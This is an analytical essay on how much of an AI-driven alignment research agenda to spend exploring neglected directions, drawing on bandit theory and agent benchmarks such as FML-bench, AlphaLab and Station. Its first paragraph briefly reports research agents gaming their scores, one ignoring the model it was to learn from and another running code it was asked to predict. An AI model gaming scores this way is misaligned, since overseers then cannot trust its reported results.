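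Gradable problems can also look better than they are, because agents learn to exploit the score. On math tasks, one of Anthropic's agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the small model it was supposed to learn from. Another agent was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but it ran them instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these attempts. If a tenth of A's failures were mistaken for successes, A's apparent success rate would rise from 30% to 37%, and B would need even stronger results to compete.

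Anthropic suggests that a large volume of experiments might make up for an AI's poor sense of which ideas are promising. That is plausible when a score can quickly identify the good ideas. But running a thousand projects that nobody can grade would not change the allocator's estimate of B. Wen and colleagues accordingly expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

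They hope that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help with problems that have no clear score. Anthropic describes using such methods to train models to judge "fuzzier" work, such as how well an agent scopes a research project. A model trained this way would give an allocator early feedback on B, but its judgments would be another surrogate. The developers would have to test it on problems with known outcomes, and it might be less accurate on problems without them.

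Until such judges exist, people can fund the ungradable directions separately, so that direction B doesn't have to compete with A on a score that only A can earn. Wen and colleagues argue that handing well-specified problems to AI would give human researchers more time for vaguer and riskier work.

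## How large should the exploration share be, and when should it shrink?

The right exploration share depends mainly on how many later projects can use the findings. The share can shrink as that number falls, or once neglected directions have had a fair test. The share should not shrink to zero if the value of directions changes over time.

### A break-even rule

Suppose an allocator is deciding whether to test direction B. The test takes n trials, and each trial loses d successes compared with another project in A. There is a probability p that B is better. If it is, the allocator switches to B and gains g successes on each of the H projects that follow. On average, the test pays if

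p × g × H > n × d.

Let n be 40, roughly the number of trials needed to overturn the confident Beta(4,36) prior. If that prior is right, B succeeds 10% of the time and A 30%, so each trial of B loses an average of d = 0.2 successes, and the whole test loses 8. If B's true rate is 50%, switching to B gains g = 0.2 successes per later project. The test is worthwhile if p, the probability that B is better, is above 4% with 1,000 later projects or above 40% with 100.

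The rule is a little too strict because it counts all 40 trials as a loss even if B turns out to be better. Counting the gains from the trials themselves lowers the two thresholds to 3.7% and 22%. The rule is also too lenient because it assumes that the test always detects a better direction. If the test misses a better direction one time in three, the original thresholds rise to 6% and 60%.

The hardest number to supply is p. An allocator with the Beta(4,36) prior would put it at 0.08%, which makes the test worth running only if 50,000 projects follow. With the vague Beta(1,4) prior, p is 24% and three trials are enough, so the test is worth running if at least seven projects follow. The rule therefore can't correct a confident mistake if the allocator supplies p itself. It is better to estimate p from the record of directions that the allocator dismissed but someone tested anyway. If 2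 out of 50 proved better, p is about 4%.

### Why a small share can be expensive

Reserving a small share for B spreads out its trials, so fewer projects remain to benefit once the trials finish. The table is based on an assumed agenda of 1,000 projects and a 40-trial test.

| Share reserved for B until the test ends | Projects before the test ends | Later projects that can benefit | Test pays if p is above |
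|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 960 | 4.2% |
| 20% | 200 | 800 | 5% |
| 10% | 400 | 600 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 4% | 1,000 | 0 | never |

If B is bad, the test loses 8 successes in every row. For a single direction, running the trials quickly and then stopping is therefore better than keeping a small quota going. Late payoffs also reduce H, because the allocator must start other projects while it waits for results.

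### Constant and shrinking shares

The total loss from a constant exploration share, like that from the permanent 10% quota described earlier, grows in proportion to time if conditions don't change. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) explains that this happens because the allocator keeps choosing at random even after it has learned which option is best.

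A shrinking share avoids this. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a schedule in which the share of random choices at project t is

K / (δ² × t),

where K is the number of directions and δ is a number smaller than the gap between the best direction and the next best. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of T. For A and B the gap is 0.2, so the share is about 50/t. The first 50 projects are entirely random, and the share falls to 5% by project 1,000.

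But the allocator doesn't know the gap, as *Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network* (2020) points out. If the allocator assumed a gap of 0.4, it would explore a quarter as much and lose the guarantee. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a schedule that works without knowing the gap. The share falls roughly as t^(−1/3), and regret grows roughly as t^(2/3), slower than linearly but much faster than logarithmically.

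| Projects so far | Random choices with a constant 10% | With a share of t^(−1/3) | With a share of 50/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 310 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 3,200 | 430 |

(The middle schedule omits some smaller factors.) Over the first 1,000 projects, both shrinking schedules explore more than the constant one, so they save trials only on longer agendas. This may be why an empirical study by Vermorel and Mohri, cited in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), found no practical advantage in shrinking the share.

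Both schedules shrink the share as the number of projects grows. That works when the exploratory choices are random. If a model fills the exploratory slots with variations on A, the share shrinks on schedule even though B has had no trials. A safer rule would reduce B's share only as matured projects in B accumulate.

### When the value of directions changes

Research directions can become better or worse over time. Wen and colleagues, for example, thought some ideas that failed on small models might work on more capable ones. An allocator that stopped exploring after an accurate test of B would miss such a change.

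Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how much change costs. They add up the largest change in any direction's success rate from each project to the next, and call the upper limit on this total the variation budget, V. If B rises from 20% to 50% and A stays the same, the total is 0.3, whether B rises suddenly or gradually. They compare the allocator with one that always knows which direction is currently best. The lowest worst-case regret that any method can achieve is of the order of

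(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

If an agenda becomes ten times longer and the total amount of change, V, stays the same, this regret grows by a factor of about 4.6. If change continues at the same pace, V grows tenfold, and so does the regret. Under steady change, even the best method can therefore lose a fixed amount per project in the worst case.

Old results make an estimate more precise but may no longer be true, so Besbes and colleagues describe a choice between remembering and forgetting them. Their method discards everything it has learned at regular intervals and makes a share of its choices at random. That share depends on the pace of change and stays the same throughout the agenda. For two directions, 1,000 projects and a total change (V) of 1, the method restarts every 112 projects and makes 8.5% of its choices at random. If the same total change is spread over 10,000 projects, it restarts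 every 518 projects and the random share is 3.9%.

Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that an allocator can also achieve the best possible order of regret without discarding everything, by using only a recent window of results or gradually giving old results less weight. Reducing the weight of old results could help a direction rated low with high confidence. If the allocator halves the counts in B's prior, from Beta(4,36) to Beta(2,18), its estimate for B is still 10%, but the chance that B beats A rises from 0.08% to 1%, and B needs about 20 trials instead of 40 to overtake A.

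The break-even rule gives a rough interval for rechecking B. Suppose that in every 100 projects there is a 1% chance that B becomes better than A, and that discovering this would help 1,000 later projects. A 40-trial check then breaks even if about 400 projects have passed since the last one. Checking that often takes a tenth of the budget, so this pace of change could justify a permanent quota for B of at most about 10%. Faster change makes a new check more likely to find that B has become better, but it also makes the result outdated sooner, which reduces H.

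These results describe the worst case, and the method Besbes and colleagues propose needs to know V in advance. In research, though, an allocator can sometimes see the event that makes an old direction worth retrying, such as the release of a more capable model. The allocator could then run a group of checks after each release and explore less in between.

### Evidence for exploring less

*FML-bench*, published in May 2026, provides the strongest experimental case against more exploration. It compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, running each agent three times per task. Each run had 100 steps, and each step tested a change to the code. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same tools for editing code and running experiments, so only their search strategies differed.

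A greedy hill-climber with a keep-or-revert rule improved scores by an average of 0.192, where 1 is usually the full range of a task's score. The best tree-search agent averaged 0.193. Another tree-search agent, which used the standard optimism bonus, tied for last at 0.132.

The study also found that runs tended to get higher final scores when they improved on the starting code earlier, and when they moved far from that code in a few consistent directions. The number of different kinds of solution in a run had a correlation of just 0.01 with its final score.

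These correlations combine easy and hard tasks, which could produce some of the pattern. On a task where most changes help, an agent will improve early and also finish with a large gain, even if the early improvement didn't contribute to later ones. *FML-bench* splits the tasks in half by how readily the agents found improvements. On the nine harder tasks, early improvement had no association with the final score, and runs did better when more of their gains came in the second half of the run. The advantage of focused exploration was not statistically significant in either group of tasks, although smaller samples make any effect harder to detect.

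The hill-climber ranked first on the nine easier tasks and sixth of seven on the harder ones. An adaptive agent, also among the seven, had the best overall average at 0.208. It begins with greedy search and opens up to three branches if the score has risen by less than about 0.025 over 50 steps, so it can't widen its search until the second half of a run. This schedule is the opposite of a taper, and its result is some evidence for exploring when easy gains run out. However, the researchers designed the agent after seeing how the others did, and set one of its thresholds using earlier runs on the same tasks.

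Diversity could still be useful even though it was not associated with the score. Audran-Reiss and colleagues varied diversity directly and found that agents told to propose similar ideas won fewer medals in machine-learning competitions.

### Can short tests settle a question about long agendas?

Short tests can show that exploration wastes part of a short budget, but they are weak evidence about a long agenda. In a 100-step run, a 40-trial test leaves at most 60 steps that can benefit from the result, so by the break-even rule p must be above 67%. An agent that explored as much as a 1,000-project agenda requires would rightly score lower on *FML-bench* than one that explored less. Each test there also takes 40 minutes or less and gives an immediate score, so the benchmark can't measure benefits that come late or go to a different project.

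Results from short runs may not carry over to longer ones for another reason. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave one agent several time limits with nearly identical instructions. The agent's performance at the same elapsed time differed significantly depending on the limit. The study suggests that the agent adjusts how much it explores to the time limit, although it measured scores, not exploration. If so, the agent would explore a different amount in a one-hour run than in the first hour of a long run.

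Making the runs longer is not enough either. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which long coding sessions improved faster at first than repeated independent attempts but later fell behind, so several short sessions could beat a long one on the same budget. The paper also describes a system that restarts an agent inside the conversation in which it had decided to stop. The agent mostly uses the additional computing to repeat that decision. A fair test of long-run exploration would need many projects, a shared record that carries over between sessions, and a score that includes later projects.

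### A taper written into a prompt

*AlphaLab* has one of the clearest examples of a taper in practice. A model called the Strategist proposes experiments, with a budget of 50 per campaign, and its instructions become narrower as the budget runs down:

| Experiments left | Instruction |
|---|---|
| More than 20 | Explore freely across different designs |
| 10 to 20 | Focus on the most promising directions so far |
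| 5 to 10 | Make only confident refinements of the best results |
| Fewer than 5 | Run only what is strongly expected to beat the best result |

The direction of this taper is sensible, because H falls with every experiment. Yu and colleagues' agent also did better when its exploration adapted to the remaining budget than when the setting was fixed. But *AlphaLab* never compared the taper with a constant instruction. In most campaigns, the best score was within 5% of its final value by experiment 25 to 30, about when the instructions begin to narrow.

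Models told to explore freely didn't always do so. In a traffic-forecasting campaign, Claude Opus 4.6 settled on one type of forecasting model after about ten experiments and spent the other 40 or so refining it. Fourteen of those experiments adjusted the model's finished forecasts, and none gave a meaningful improvement. GPT-5.2 had the same instructions, and its ten best results came from several types of model.

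It is unclear whether settling early did any harm. Opus had about 3% lower error in the main results. But an appendix reports a much better result for GPT-5.2, using a type of model that Opus never tried, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It lists early convergence among the system's main limitations and calls for "explicit diversity budgets".

### Changing direction too fast or too slowly

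An allocator can also waste its exploration by abandoning a direction before it has run enough trials to overturn the prior.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried to prevent this in Station, a system where six agents choose their own research directions and share their findings. The tasks are open-ended, and no score shows whether an agent is making progress. Du and Chung worried about the streetlight effect, in which researchers study what is easy to study instead of what matters.

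A run lasts 300 rounds. Each agent must commit to its chosen direction for at least 60 of them, and another agent, the Supervisor, rejects almost every request to leave early. The Supervisor may not suggest directions itself. Every 50 rounds, an agent must also review its work from the viewpoint of an outside expert. In response to one review prompt, the agent must assess both whether it has been jumping between directions after a few failures and whether it has become stuck on a futile one, and then propose a policy on when to switch.

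Du and Chung measured how many of a published paper's findings the agents could rediscover without seeing the paper. On a task about how a game-playing AI plans ahead, the full system recovered 75.8% of the findings. Without the Supervisor and the reviews, it recovered 57.9%, and the average time spent on a direction fell from 67.0 to 55.5 rounds. The loss was greatest for findings that required agents to build on their earlier discoveries.

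This supports a minimum period of commitment, but it comes from three runs of each version on one task. The experiment removed both mechanisms together, so it can't show which one mattered.

Commitment also wastes rounds when the chosen direction is poor. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 agent proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5. Holding an agent to such a proposal for 60 rounds uses a fifth of the run. A minimum commitment period therefore needs to end with a review, as it does in Station, and its length should depend on how many trials it takes to learn something. A minimum period does not replace a quota, because agents that all overlook direction B will stay committed to other directions.

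### One run or a whole agenda

Reducing exploration as a run's budget is spent assumes that nothing learned in the run will matter afterwards. This is reasonable for a single project with a deadline. If ten experiments remain, a discovery in the next one can improve at most the nine after it.

Later runs in a research agenda can also use the discovery. Suppose 1,000 projects are divided into ten runs of 100, and each run is planned to maximize its own successes. A 40-trial test of B would leave only 60 projects in the same run to benefit, so no run should include the test unless p is above 67%. For the agenda as a whole, a test at the start is worthwhile if p is above 4.2%. If p is between those two figures, the agenda can stay locked into its current method even though the decision in each of the ten runs is sensible for that run.

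Restarting the taper in each run gives B ten chances, but this helps only if the runs share a record, so that their trials add up.

A shared record can also preserve mistakes. *AlphaLab*'s Strategist keeps a "playbook" of lessons, and in one campaign it adopted a rule to cancel all remaining variants of a technique that had failed on two similar tasks. A technique that works half the time fails twice in a row 25% of the time. Dropping it may be reasonable with 20 experiments left, but a later campaign that inherited the rule could avoid the technique indefinitely. The record should therefore include the number of trials behind each rejection and a date or event that makes the technique eligible again.

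An agenda with no end date still needs a value for H. If each project carries a 0.1% chance that the comparison between A and B stops mattering, because researchers move on to other questions or the funding ends, H is about 1,000. Unlike the number of experiments left in a run, this H doesn't fall as work proceeds.

The exploration budget therefore has to be set for the whole agenda rather than within individual runs. An agenda-level rule could assign 40 projects to B based on their benefits across all later runs. The run that carries out those projects could still explore less over time within B, trying varied projects at first and refining the best ones near the end.
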